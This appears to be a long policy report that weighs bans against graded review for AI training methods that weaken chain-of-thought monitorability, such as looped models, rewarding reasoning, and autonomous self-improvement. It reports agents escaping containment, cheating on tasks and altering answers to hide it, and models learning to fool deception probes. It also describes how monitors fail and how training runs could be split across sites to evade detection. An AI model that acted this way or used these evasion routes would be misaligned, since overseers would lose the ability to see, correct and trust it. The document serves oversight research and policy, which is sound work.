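However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* warns against generalising. The finding depends on how Google designed and trained this particular model, and extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only results might make a similar model's internal states much more opaque. The company therefore could not rely on DeepMind's result for its own looped model. If it qualified for a milder tier with similar evidence, it would need to repeat the tests after any major further training.

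### What the company submits, and who decides

Redwood's proposal also suggests what an application might contain. The company would report the depth of its near-frontier models and disclose whether they exchange messages or store memories in a form people cannot read. It could also test the model on tasks without letting it write out its reasoning, and compare its improvement on those tests with its overall improvement. If four passes through the loop raised scores on those tests much more than expected from past progress, the loop would probably be moving reasoning out of the written text.

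The company would also publish a policy stating what evidence would convince it that a suspect architecture doesn't reduce monitorability, and how it trades monitorability against performance. Publishing this before the results come in would make it harder for the company to hide lowering its standard afterwards.

Companies will want to protect their designs. Redwood Research suggests that an outside evaluator could verify the figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. This is a weaker check than reading the code, but better than the current situation. The post *What is neuralese?* points out that outsiders have no direct evidence for OpenAI's claims about Astra's depth or its effect on monitorability.

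In the middle tier, independent assessors might be enough. In the top tier, a public authority would have to decide. Mark and Scher conclude that in the United States this authority would need a new statute, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect Congress to clearly authorise rules of great economic and political importance. They also advise regulators to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. This especially affects the withdrawal of permission, because US law generally protects a permission someone already holds more strongly than one they have only applied for.

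Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms as speech, but not its weights. They expect courts to accept an approval process for models. A rule that classified AI research as secret would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A permit system could therefore stop a company from training a large looped model while leaving its researchers free to publish the technique, which competitors abroad could use.

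A more radical design requires no application. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an international scheme called Plan A, in which the participants can see almost all of one another's AI research. If some of them dislike a method, they discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Rivals would learn about the looped model while it was still an experiment, and many more experts would examine it than any agency could employ. But the rivals would also learn how to build it, so the scheme depends on the participants being able to enforce any ban they agree on.

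### Conditions, checks and withdrawal

An approval for the looped model would probably come with conditions. The regulator might limit the model to four passes in use as well as in training, forbid the company to grade the model's chain of thought, and require new tests after further reinforcement learning. The regulator could also set a standard for protecting the weights. Belfield would raise that standard as models become more capable, using a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The third level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the highest levels should resist governments. In 2024, he wrote that no company had reached the third level.

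Checking that a training run exists is easier than checking how it works. Belfield proposes that auditors receive anonymised reports from the largest data centres. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Because the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, this check could expose a secret training run but could not detect a fifth pass through the layers.

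Chips could enforce some permissions directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would block a very large training run, or a particular type of run, unless an authority had issued a cryptographic licence. The authority would still need to know what the run involved before licensing it. Someone would have to inspect the code and settings to confirm the number of passes, and an embedded evaluator would be well placed to do this.

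The company may also break a condition without knowing it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors at Anthropic that exposed models' chains of thought to the signal used to train them. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected far fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6. If a company can miss such errors in its own training, a regulator cannot rely on the company's signed declaration that it never graded the reasoning.

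The simplest way to withdraw permission is to let it expire. A chip licence can have a time limit, so the authority only has to refuse to renew it when a developer breaks the rules. Belfield would also halt training runs that don't comply, and would allow developers access to large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. These powers work best before and during training. Once the looped model exists, withdrawal has to cover its use inside the company too, and if the company has published the weights, it is too late to withdraw permission. A cautious regulator would therefore forbid publishing the weights in the original permit.

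### Five levels for pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out a tier system for biological training data. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels classify data by what an AI model could learn from them, with tighter restrictions at each higher level. The name recalls laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Main safeguards |
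|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, detection of unusual behaviour, risk scores |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Accredited identity | As level 1, plus hardware keys, hidden marks that trace leaks, and monitoring across institutions |
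| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use | As level 2, plus work inside a secure research facility |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Screening in advance | As level 3, plus stricter identity checks and full records of where data came from |

At the two highest levels, scientists would send their code to a trusted research environment instead of downloading the data. Such an environment is a secure computing facility that releases only checked results. If scientists trained a model there on highly hazardous data, the facility should not let them take the raw weights away.

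The procedure leaves fairly little to individual judgement. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules specifying which virus families, types of data and quantities belong at each level. Scientists would classify their planned data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also apply to privately funded work, but only to newly created data. Officials would lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, because fast sharing saves lives then.

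Some experimental evidence supports grading data in this way. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses because their developers had left out viral data. When researchers trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting such sequences. This also shows why the proposal restricts access to data, because a developer who leaves hazardous data out of an open model cannot stop someone else from adding them later.

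The order of the levels is less certain. Bloomfield and colleagues rank laboratory measurements of what a virus does above plain genetic sequences because they assume such measurements are especially useful for dangerous purposes. But they note that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If future models can learn enough from sequences, level 1 data will be more dangerous than the scale implies, and the board will have to reclassify them.

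Setting similar levels for recurrent depth would need much more guesswork. Biologists can describe what a set of measurements contains before anyone trains a model on it. Engineers can calculate how much a looped model could compute without writing out its steps, but they cannot calculate what it will use that capacity for.

### A test on the finished model

Under a proposal that safety researchers debated in 2026, permission would depend on whether overseers can catch the finished model committing sabotage. AI companies would agree to use a model internally only if it failed to complete difficult acts of sabotage without a monitor noticing. Testers would tell the model to attempt the sabotage and would try hard to draw out its best performance, in order to measure its ability rather than its inclination. The monitor could use whatever interpretability tools the company uses in practice.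 The agreement might begin as a joint statement by the companies or a transparency rule, and legislation could follow.

The case for this test starts from companies' risk reports on their own models, which depend heavily on the claim that current models cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. That claim is plausible mainly because models still have to write down most of the planning. On this view, looping a model or grading its chain of thought matters to the extent that it weakens the claim, and a test can measure that directly. A developer who thinks its tools can read a looped model's internal numbers, or that grading the chain of thought makes a model more open, could try to prove it.

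If the company's four-pass model gets its sabotage past the monitor, the company could improve the monitor until it catches the model, reduce the passes to two and test again, or return to the old architecture. The test would also stop an ordinary transformer that had become good at hiding sabotage, whereas a ban on loops would allow it. Supporters of review see both features as major advantages, because the rule targets the harm directly and a developer can regain permission by improving its oversight.

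Testing a model after training can detect only the harms that testers thought to include, and critics doubt that a company will shelve a model it has already paid to train. Testers also can't easily be sure that a model has shown everything it can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that highly advanced models may learn to hide their intentions deliberately. A review before training has to rely on a proxy for the harm, so it has much the same trouble targeting the harm itself as a ban does.

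If the company tries to regain permission by adjusting its monitor until it catches the looped model's sabotage, the monitor may detect little beyond the sabotage used in the test. Testers would need new tasks after every adjustment, ideally ones the company had never seen. The DiffusionGemma study still makes the basic idea credible, because better methods of reading a model changed how opaque its architecture appeared.

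### Can reviewers keep up?

Another claimed advantage is that review lets useful work proceed. If the looped model turned out to be cheaper, more capable and easy enough to monitor, a ban would have prevented those benefits. This argument is much weaker if the decision takes so long that the company gives up or a less careful competitor gets there first. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines because US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request. Legislators would then have to decide whether a missed deadline means approval or refusal. Automatic approval would allow projects that an overworked regulator hasn't examined, while automatic refusal would in effect ban them.

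In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that licensing suits AI. They argue that the best ways to make AI systems safe can change every year and that most government agencies lack the expertise to identify new ones. As a possible alternative, they suggest making developers presumptively liable for part of the damage when someone uses their systems to cause serious harm. This would give developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards without waiting for instructions.

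Their objection is narrow and does not rule out all review. They say only that AI's rapid development "could make traditional licensing more challenging", in a passage about safeguards against malicious users. In the same chapter, they support mandatory government testing of those safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They also worry about AI systems that conduct AI research without people. They expect a full-speed attempt at this to end in a loss of control, and they call such a project "currently ill-advised".

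Liability would do little about the looped model. The immediate harm is that overseers can see less of its reasoning, and nobody can sue over that. If the model later helped cause a catastrophe, investigators might struggle to show that the loop was responsible, and the company might not be able to pay the damages. Liability works better for harms that are limited in size and easy to trace.

The point about expertise is harder to answer. A permit system can put the burden of proof on the developer, so officials wouldn't have to invent the best safeguards. They would still need to recognise a weak safety case and to know when a test of unwritten reasoning had failed to bring out a model's abilities. Dean Ball raised similar doubts in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026. He pointed out that no safety or security standards existed for frontier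 models, but he did not support imposing any then because he was sceptical that policymakers could design them. Outside assessors could supply some of the missing knowledge if they are reliable and independent enough.

Speed may be an even bigger problem. Belfield thought in 2024 that review would be a light burden because only a few companies could do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. According to Ball, new models were arriving every three to four months by early 2026, and automated research might shorten the interval to one or two months. At that faster rate, three to six models would appear between Redwood's six-monthly reports. Mark and Scher support approval in principle but also warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

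A regulator could save time by reviewing a design once instead of reviewing every model. Aviation regulators do this when they approve an aircraft's design and then, separately, a factory's production of copies. An AI company might get approval for looped models of up to four passes, trained by a specified procedure, and then only have to notify the regulator of each new model within those limits. But aircraft built to one design behave nearly the same way, while two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently if their training data or rewards differ. The approval would therefore have to cover the training procedure in some detail, and a company that changes its procedure every few months would soon need a new approval.

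## The argument for a flat ban, premise by premise

Graded review works only if someone can refuse a project when the evidence turns against it. Supporters of a flat ban doubt that anyone can, because by the time reviewers know enough to refuse, refusal has become very expensive. They made this case in pieces during the 2026 debate over hidden reasoning, and the pieces fit together as four premises and a conclusion:

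1. Some training methods risk harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Evidence of that harm will come late or never.
3. Once a company has built a costly model, the people judging it are under pressure to approve it.
4. A simple rule made beforehand escapes that pressure.
5. Governments should therefore ban these methods now.

### Can anyone reverse the harm?

Regulators usually learn from mistakes. If a new medicine injures patients, officials can withdraw it and test the next one differently. They can't do this if the first serious mistake leaves people unable to correct it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, fears such a mistake. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, an AFP interview from September 2026, he gave the destruction of humanity as the extreme case. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how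 to build safe superintelligence*, Wiblin (2026) quotes him as saying that "even a 1% chance" of something going very badly wrong "is not acceptable to me".

The 1% standard fails to single out any method. If every frontier model carries a risk of that size, the standard rules out ordinary transformers as well as looped ones. Supporters of banning loops have to show that loops add more risk than the ban would add by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

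The premise also fits some methods better than others. A developer who trains a model on dangerous virology data and publishes the weights cannot undo it. A company that trains a looped model on its own computers can still delete it, so the harm becomes permanent only if the model does something irreversible first or the industry comes to depend on the design. Some supporters of a ban add that unwritten reasoning may make a model more likely to scheme (strategically pursue hidden goals). That would make the premise much stronger for looped models, but it is still a conjecture.

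### Does the evidence come too late?

A method that makes reasoning harder to read also removes some of the evidence that would reveal the damage. According to Redwood Research, overseers may then fail to notice that a model is gaming its tests, or they may notice bad behaviour but take it for an honest mistake because the written reasoning gave no sign of intent.

Tests on the finished model only partly make up for this, because a readable chain of thought can reveal a plan that nobody thought to test for. The damage may also show up only as a faster trend over several generations of models.

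Still, there have been warnings. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI disclosed it. Bengio said on 23 September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had altered their answers to hide it. He said many independent experts had validated these findings. So people caught agents that were trying to evade detection, and caught them before anything irreversible happened. But nobody knows how many others went unnoticed, and an incident like this doesn't show which training method caused it.

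A company could run a controlled experiment by training two small models that differ only in the loop and comparing how well monitors catch each one misbehaving. This would cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs, but the result might not hold for a much larger model after far more reinforcement learning. So there is good reason to expect evidence to come late, but much less reason to expect that it will never come.

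### The fight over a finished model

The third premise began as an objection to the outcome test, under which a company could use a model internally only if monitors catch its attempts at sabotage. Critics expect a struggle inside the company each time, because staff will have worked on the model for months and will want to use it. The incentives all favour approval, yet someone must judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, whether the results apply to real work, and whether an improved monitor is now good enough.

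In theory, a company whose model fails can go back to its old architecture and retrain. Because retraining is so expensive, the critics expect companies to look for something cheaper, such as a little extra training to "fix" the model's monitorability. The same people would then have to judge whether the fix worked.

Even an honest manager faces this pressure, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a looped model is worth $0.5 billion more to a company than an ordinary one, that either costs $1 billion to train, and that the company would lose $10 billion if the loop led to a disaster. Before training, the company should drop the loop if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 5%, since 5% of $10 billion is the $0.5 billion it would give up. After training, dropping the loop also means paying for a second run, which raises the total cost to $1.5 billion and the threshold to 15%. An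 honest manager who believes the risk is 10% would therefore drop the loop at the planning stage but keep it once the model had been trained.

But if a regulator counts everyone's losses, and the disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, the thresholds are 0.05% before training and 0.15% afterwards. Any serious evidence of danger would exceed both. The timing argument is therefore much stronger against letting companies judge their own models than against letting an independent authority judge them, provided the authority can resist lobbying.

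Supporters of the outcome test reply that a method is easier to stop once there is evidence against it. They would rather wait for clear results and then argue for removing a loop from the next training run than oppose it on theory alone. The figures support this, because the company has to pay for the next run whichever design it uses. The threshold therefore falls back to 5%, and the company now knows more.

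This is a good answer if the first looped model does no lasting harm and the company can easily go back. Supporters of a ban doubt that going back would be easy. If the evidence takes several generations to become clear, the company may by then have built its software, chips and research plans around loops. Supporters would rather have the argument before anyone has invested much in the technique.

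Companies sometimes discard expensive work, as Anthropic did with three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. But three days is a small part of the effort behind a frontier model, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a company would abandon a finished one.

### Does a rule made beforehand escape the pressure?

Before training starts, no launch date or sales forecast depends on the finished model, and an inspector can see whether the design contains a forbidden loop. Supporters of a ban also argue that now is a good time to agree on a rule because concern about AI is unusually high, but the politics are mixed. According to The Straits Times, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" on 14 September 2026. Two days later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite the largest AI companies to talks on pacing their work.

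A ban shifts some of the pressure to the rule itself. Companies can lobby over its definition and exemptions, and they can lobby for repeal if a foreign competitor gets excellent results from the forbidden method. By then, people will be able to see what the ban made companies give up, but not the disaster it may have prevented.

Lawmakers would also be writing the rule when they know least. Some safety researchers think terms like "neuralese" are too vague to turn into binding rules that officials could enforce consistently. Others answer that there is an exact mathematical definition for one dangerous class, architectures that set no limit on how long a model can compute without writing anything readable. One participant in the debate put the chance that such designs become a problem at about 25%, but thought the problem could then quickly become much more dangerous. Banning that class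 would matter a great deal if developers wanted to use the designs, and would barely restrict them otherwise.

### Why the premises don't yet justify a ban

Even if all four premises are true, they support only making the decision before training. Requiring companies to get a permit first would do that, and so would a moratorium until researchers can reliably read a model's internal numbers.

A ban keeps the question closed. Under a permit system, a company can apply again with each new design, often after its researchers have spent months on prototypes, so some of the pressure returns and officials must keep finding the energy to refuse. Keeping the question closed is an advantage only if the answer should nearly always be no. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the forbidden uses are rarely worth their risk, which the point about timing can't establish.

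### The "most forbidden technique"

The AI industry already has an informal norm that resembles a flat ban. In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training a model with the tools people use to find out what it is thinking "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should reward only the final output, because rewarding a model for looking good to a tool that examines its reasoning teaches it to defeat the tool. Experiments show that models penalized for revealing bad intentions in their reasoning can learn to hide those intentions and still misbehave.

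The argument for a ban applies unusually well to the norm against scoring a model's reasoning during training. The damage is hard to notice because the reasoning looks better as it becomes less informative. A developer can also follow the rule without giving up an architecture, by keeping the reasoning hidden from whatever scores the model.

Critics object mainly to the norm's breadth. They point out that all training for good behaviour rewards some imperfect measure of it, and that the final answer is also an imperfect measure. They would let developers train on any measure as long as other, sufficiently different measures stay out of training and can be used to check the result.

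Their best evidence concerns probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal numbers to estimate things such as whether it is being deceptive. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues gave models programming tasks where they could see the test and cheat by writing the expected answer into their code. The researchers reduced the reward whenever a probe detected deception. Some models learned to fool the probe through what they wrote, such as by presenting the cheat as a sensible engineering decision. But when the researchers made the penalty large enough, and also penalised models for straying far from their original way of writing, they got honest models that passed all their tests as often as models with no incentive to cheat. This result held for all four models in the study.

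The same experiments suggest that obeying the norm doesn't keep the detectors reliable. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, lowered the scores of several general-purpose deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The models seemed to have started representing this kind of cheating as honest. A new probe trained on this specific kind of cheating still scored 1.

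Gupta and Jenner report less reassuring results in *RL-Obfuscation*, where they rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe failed to catch. About 30% of the evasion remained when they compared the original and trained models on identical text, so the models' internal numbers had changed as well as their wording. Unlike the programming tasks, this setting gave the models no honest way to earn a high reward. The contrast suggests that training with a probe is safer when the model can easily succeed by behaving well, which could be a condition for exceptions to a ban.

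Prasad and colleagues (2026) met that condition when they used probes to discourage false statements, since "I don't know" is always an available answer. Their model was 58% less likely to produce made-up claims when it ran with the probes. They also applied the probes to a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not earn reward by changing its internal numbers.

This is a good case for allowing some training with probes, but a much weaker one for grading the chain of thought. Developers can keep several probes out of training, each built from different data or reading a different layer, and can train new ones afterwards. Every monitor of the chain of thought reads the same text, so if training stops a plan from appearing in that text, they all miss it. People can also read chains of thought directly, which they cannot do with a model's internal numbers.

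Even a narrower ban on using reasoning text in training could block useful safety work if it were worded broadly. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluator, relied on readable chains of thought when they trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert misbehaviour, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But a fall in observed misconduct is harder to trust if the training also affected what the model reveals. The evidence so far supports a strict rule against rewarding reasoning for how it looks, but case-by-case decisions on probes.

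### How Anthropic broke the norm by accident

A developer could break a ban on rewarding reasoning by accident. The larger of Anthropic's two technical errors exposed the chain of thought to the reward signal in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and engineering. The earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, when the effect on behaviour may be larger. Opus 4 was also trained this way, apparently because of confusion over whether Anthropic wanted to avoid such training at all.

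Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of work would have uncovered the larger error while it was affecting Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A process that reliably caught such errors before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. An auditor could read random samples of exactly what the scoring procedure receives. If 8% of samples contain reasoning, the chance of finding at least one among 100 random samples is more than 99.9% (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). For an error that affects 0.01% of samples, the chance is about 1%, and the auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

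An automatic check would work better for rare errors. Software changes only the reasoning in a finished attempt and scores it again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting the reward. An inspector could demand this check for every type of training task, so a ban on direct grading is fairly easy to audit if the company cooperates.

It is less clear how much monitorability the ban would preserve. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. The models don't separate their reasoning sharply from their answers, so rewards for good answers probably shape the reasoning too, and a company that passed every audit could still end up with a misleading chain of thought.

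The accidents also expose a gap in the fourth premise. If a law had banned this kind of training, officials would have discovered the breach after Anthropic had built the model. They could have ordered the company to discard it, fined the company and let it keep the model, or excused the breach as unintentional. They would have faced strong pressure to approve an expensive finished model, just as under an outcome test. A ban avoids that pressure only when developers obey it or inspectors catch a breach early. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting the penalty in advance, but a rule that required destroying a valuable model over an error in 0.01% of its training would give staff a strong reason not to report the error.

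### Bengio's call to ban autonomous self-improvement

In September 2026 Bengio called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, according to the Pakistani outlet BOL News. It reported that he argued AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if this could put them beyond meaningful human oversight. Someone would have to judge when that condition applies.

In his own writings that month, Bengio explains the fear but proposes a different remedy. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September, argues that a model trained by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. Larger models trained for longer get better at finding actions that serve those goals. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a model may act as if it wanted both, although nobody asked it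 to. He expects such misbehaviour to worsen as capabilities grow, unless developers change the principles they use to train their most advanced models.

He presents these claims as hypotheses. If they are right, letting such a system design its successor unsupervised would be reckless. But the cause he identifies is also present in the reinforcement learning that every leading company uses, so a ban on autonomous self-improvement would not remove it.

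In his Security Council speech, Bengio asks for licensing like that in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and says developers must show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". He doesn't mention self-improvement. His proposal is graded review with a heavy burden of proof. It is compatible with a ban on one extreme practice, but it means one of the best-known supporters of a ban wants review for everything else.

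The timing argument works better for this ban than for a ban on loops. BOL News reports that OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today, and that Anthropic says its systems cannot yet build their own successors. If so, no company would have to give up a model it has already paid for. This opportunity may be short. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

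The second premise is also plausible here, because if successors arrived quickly, there would be little time to gather evidence about any of them. The argument is weakest where it depends on a line between assistance and autonomy, because companies are handing over research tasks gradually and may never make a single decision to remove people from the process.

Others want something closer to a moratorium. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, wants countries to press companies to limit self-improvement until research has made it safe, and cites the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, in support. Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. His demand also covers self-improvement that isn't fully autonomous, so it would affect companies now. He doesn't say who would decide that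 the research is finished.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed a simpler rule, which Willison (2026) quoted in June. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard says the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the top model to build a better one, and the restriction would then pass to the rival. The rule would probably slow the leader and narrow its lead, which fits Howard's main concern, a dangerous concentration of power. He opposes slowing self-improvement and wants to open it up to as many people as possible.

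### What enforcement would have to monitor

Some people who responded to Bengio's call online doubted that anyone could enforce it, because governments would have to watch training systems and computing infrastructure around the world. Watching infrastructure can reveal a training run, but not what the run rewards or who planned it. Inspectors enforcing a ban on grading reasoning would also need to see what the scoring procedure receives, and those enforcing a ban on autonomous self-improvement would need records of who chose the research goals and who approved each large experiment.

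Monitoring chips can at least show inspectors where to look, but a developer could try to evade this by spreading a run over many sites. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which Belfield would require notice, needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A data centre that large is conspicuous. Divided among 30 sites, the run needs fewer than 1,000 chips at each, and reports from only the largest data centres would miss all of them. The sites would have to exchange updates over slower connections, which would slow the run. This would affect reinforcement learning less than pretraining, because separate machines can generate the model's attempts independently. A register of who owns advanced chips would make a divided run harder to hide.

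Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. If each year they cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's level, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would make the ban cover more projects, most of them harmless. Automated research may also produce these better algorithms, so a ban that fails for a while could become harder to enforce afterwards.

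Small-scale versions of the practice already exist. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) reports results on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI agents can improve a small open model by training it further. The top score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026. By August, Locus, a research system from the company Intology, had reached 44.7%. With more computing power, Locus produced versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that collectively beat the official version made by its human developers.

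Training a model of that size on a billion fragments of text takes about 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of Belfield's trigger. People can therefore develop and test the techniques on hardware that no plausible inspection system would cover, then apply them at scale when they get access to more chips. Locus's work was not recursive self-improvement, though, because the model it was improving was far weaker than the one it runs on.

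Enforcement would be most effective against the few large companies that now lead the field, because they have known locations, many employees who could report a breach, and a lot to lose in court. Embedded evaluators could check their records and code. An agreement that binds rival governments would need much more. Brakel asks countries to invest in hardware verification so that a future deal could include both China and the United States. Bengio compares the task to controlling nuclear weapons, although a reactor is much harder to hide than a change to a training program.

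Most of these difficulties apply equally to graded review, since a developer willing to break a ban could also train without a permit. But a company that might get approval has a reason to show its design to the regulator. Under a flat ban, a company that wants to use the method gains nothing by coming forward, so inspectors have to discover its plans themselves.

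## Weighing benefits against errors and safer alternatives

Bans and reviews also differ in their running costs and in the mistakes they lead to. Legal scholars discuss much the same choice in terms of rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule because legislators set it before anyone drives, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, whereas standards cost more to interpret and apply.

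The number of cases therefore matters. Suppose that writing a good definition of a forbidden loop costs as much as 100 reviews. If five companies each plan four frontier models a year, regulators would do 20 reviews a year, and the definition would take five years to pay for itself, by which time the designs may have changed. If 2,000 university groups a year also needed a decision, the definition would pay for itself in less than three weeks. On cost alone, a ban makes more sense than review when thousands of people could take up a practice, but not when only a few large projects are involved.

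Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily work out how it applies to their plans. An engineer can count the passes through a loop in minutes, but cannot know how a court will later interpret a duty to keep a model "reasonably" monitorable. A permit system avoids much of this uncertainty because officials decide before training starts. It still has the other drawback of a standard, the expense of deciding every case.

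Kaplow also distinguishes between when a law gets its content and how detailed it is. The five proposed levels for pathogen data are detailed, yet scientists would know them in advance. Graded review can therefore consist mostly of rules, with officials using judgement only for the riskiest projects.

### Counting the mistakes

Wrong decisions probably matter much more than the expense of running either system. A simple calculation, using only invented figures, illustrates how much such errors can matter.

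Developers submit proposals to use a disputed method. A share *p* of the proposals is harmful, and each of these causes harm *H* if it goes ahead. The rest are safe, and each yields a marginal benefit *B* beyond the best safer alternative. Reviewers miss a share *a* of the harmful proposals and wrongly reject a share *b* of the safe ones. Each review costs *c*. On average, reviewing a proposal is worth

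(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*B* − *paH* − *c*

The first term is the benefit from the safe projects that reviewers approve, and the second is the harm from the dangerous ones they approve. A perfectly effective ban has a value of 0 because developers keep using their existing methods.

Suppose that 5% of proposals are harmful, that a safe project yields 10 units of benefit, and that a harmful one does 1,000 units of damage. Reviewers miss 10% of harmful proposals and reject 20% of safe ones, and each review uses effort worth 1 unit. Out of 100 proposals, they approve 76 of the 95 safe ones, for a benefit of 760 units. They also approve an average of 0.5 harmful ones, which do 500 units of damage, and the reviews use effort worth 100. The net benefit is 160 units, or 1.6 per proposal, so review does better than a ban, which would yield 0.

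If reviewers miss 20% instead, review is worth −3.4 per proposal and the ban is better. Approving everything without review would be far worse than either, at −40.5 per proposal. Review and the ban are equal at a miss rate of 13.2%. If the harm is ten times as large, that break-even rate falls to 1.3%, which is the reasoning behind the view that potential catastrophes call for bans.

These figures also imply that reviewers should be strict. Each additional percentage point in the miss rate lowers the net benefit by 0.5 units per proposal, while each additional point in the rate of wrong rejections lowers it by about 0.1. If reviewers could halve their miss rate to 5% by rejecting half of all safe projects, the net benefit would still be 1.25 units per proposal. When harmful projects do this much damage, a worthwhile review may reject many safe ones, and applicants may find it hard to distinguish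 from a ban.

A safer alternative weakens the case for review just as much as a higher miss rate does. If another method supplies 7 of the 10 units of benefit, *B* falls to 3. Review with a 10% miss rate is then worth −3.72, and review would be justified only if reviewers missed fewer than 2.6% of harmful projects. At the 10% miss rate, the ban is better once an alternative supplies just over 2 of the 10 units.

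### When refused projects move elsewhere

No ban is perfectly effective. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that ending federal funding for risky pathogen experiments could push scientists towards countries with fewer restrictions or private laboratories that federal rules don't cover. If 10% of banned training runs happen elsewhere with no review, the ban is worth −4.05 per proposal, which is worse than a review that misses 20% of harmful projects.

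However, that comparison is unfair to the ban because it assumes that every company whose application fails gives up. In the last two rows of the table, 10% of those companies move elsewhere too.

| Assumptions | Review | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss 10% of harmful projects | +1.6 | 0 |
| Reviewers miss 20% | −3.4 | 0 |
| Reviewers miss 10%; a safer alternative supplies 7 of 10 units | −3.72 | 0 |
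| Reviewers miss 20%; 10% of banned projects move elsewhere | −3.4 | −4.05 |
| Reviewers miss 10%; 10% of all refused or banned projects move | −2.71 | −4.05 |
| Reviewers miss 20%; 10% of all refused or banned projects move | −7.21 | −4.05 |

If bans and individual refusals drive the same share of dangerous projects abroad, the two systems break even at a miss rate of 13.0%, almost the same as before. The possibility that projects move abroad is therefore an argument against bans only if a ban drives away a larger share of them than individual refusals do. It might, since the hope of approval gives companies a reason to stay, but showing this takes more evidence than the fact that banned work can move abroad.

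### Learning, irreversible harm and shared errors

The calculation doesn't account for reviewers improving with experience. If they miss 20% of harmful projects in the first ten cases and 10% after that, they lose 34 units over those ten cases and need another 22 proposals to make up the loss. Officials get no such practice under a ban, although they can learn something from small experiments that the ban exempts.

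The formula also treats a disaster as a large loss that the benefits of other projects can offset. If the disaster ends the benefits of all later projects, there may not be 22 more proposals to offset it. A company can postpone a project, but nobody can undo such a harm, so waiting has a value that the formula ignores. This strengthens the case for a moratorium when good evidence is likely to arrive soon, but adds little to it otherwise.

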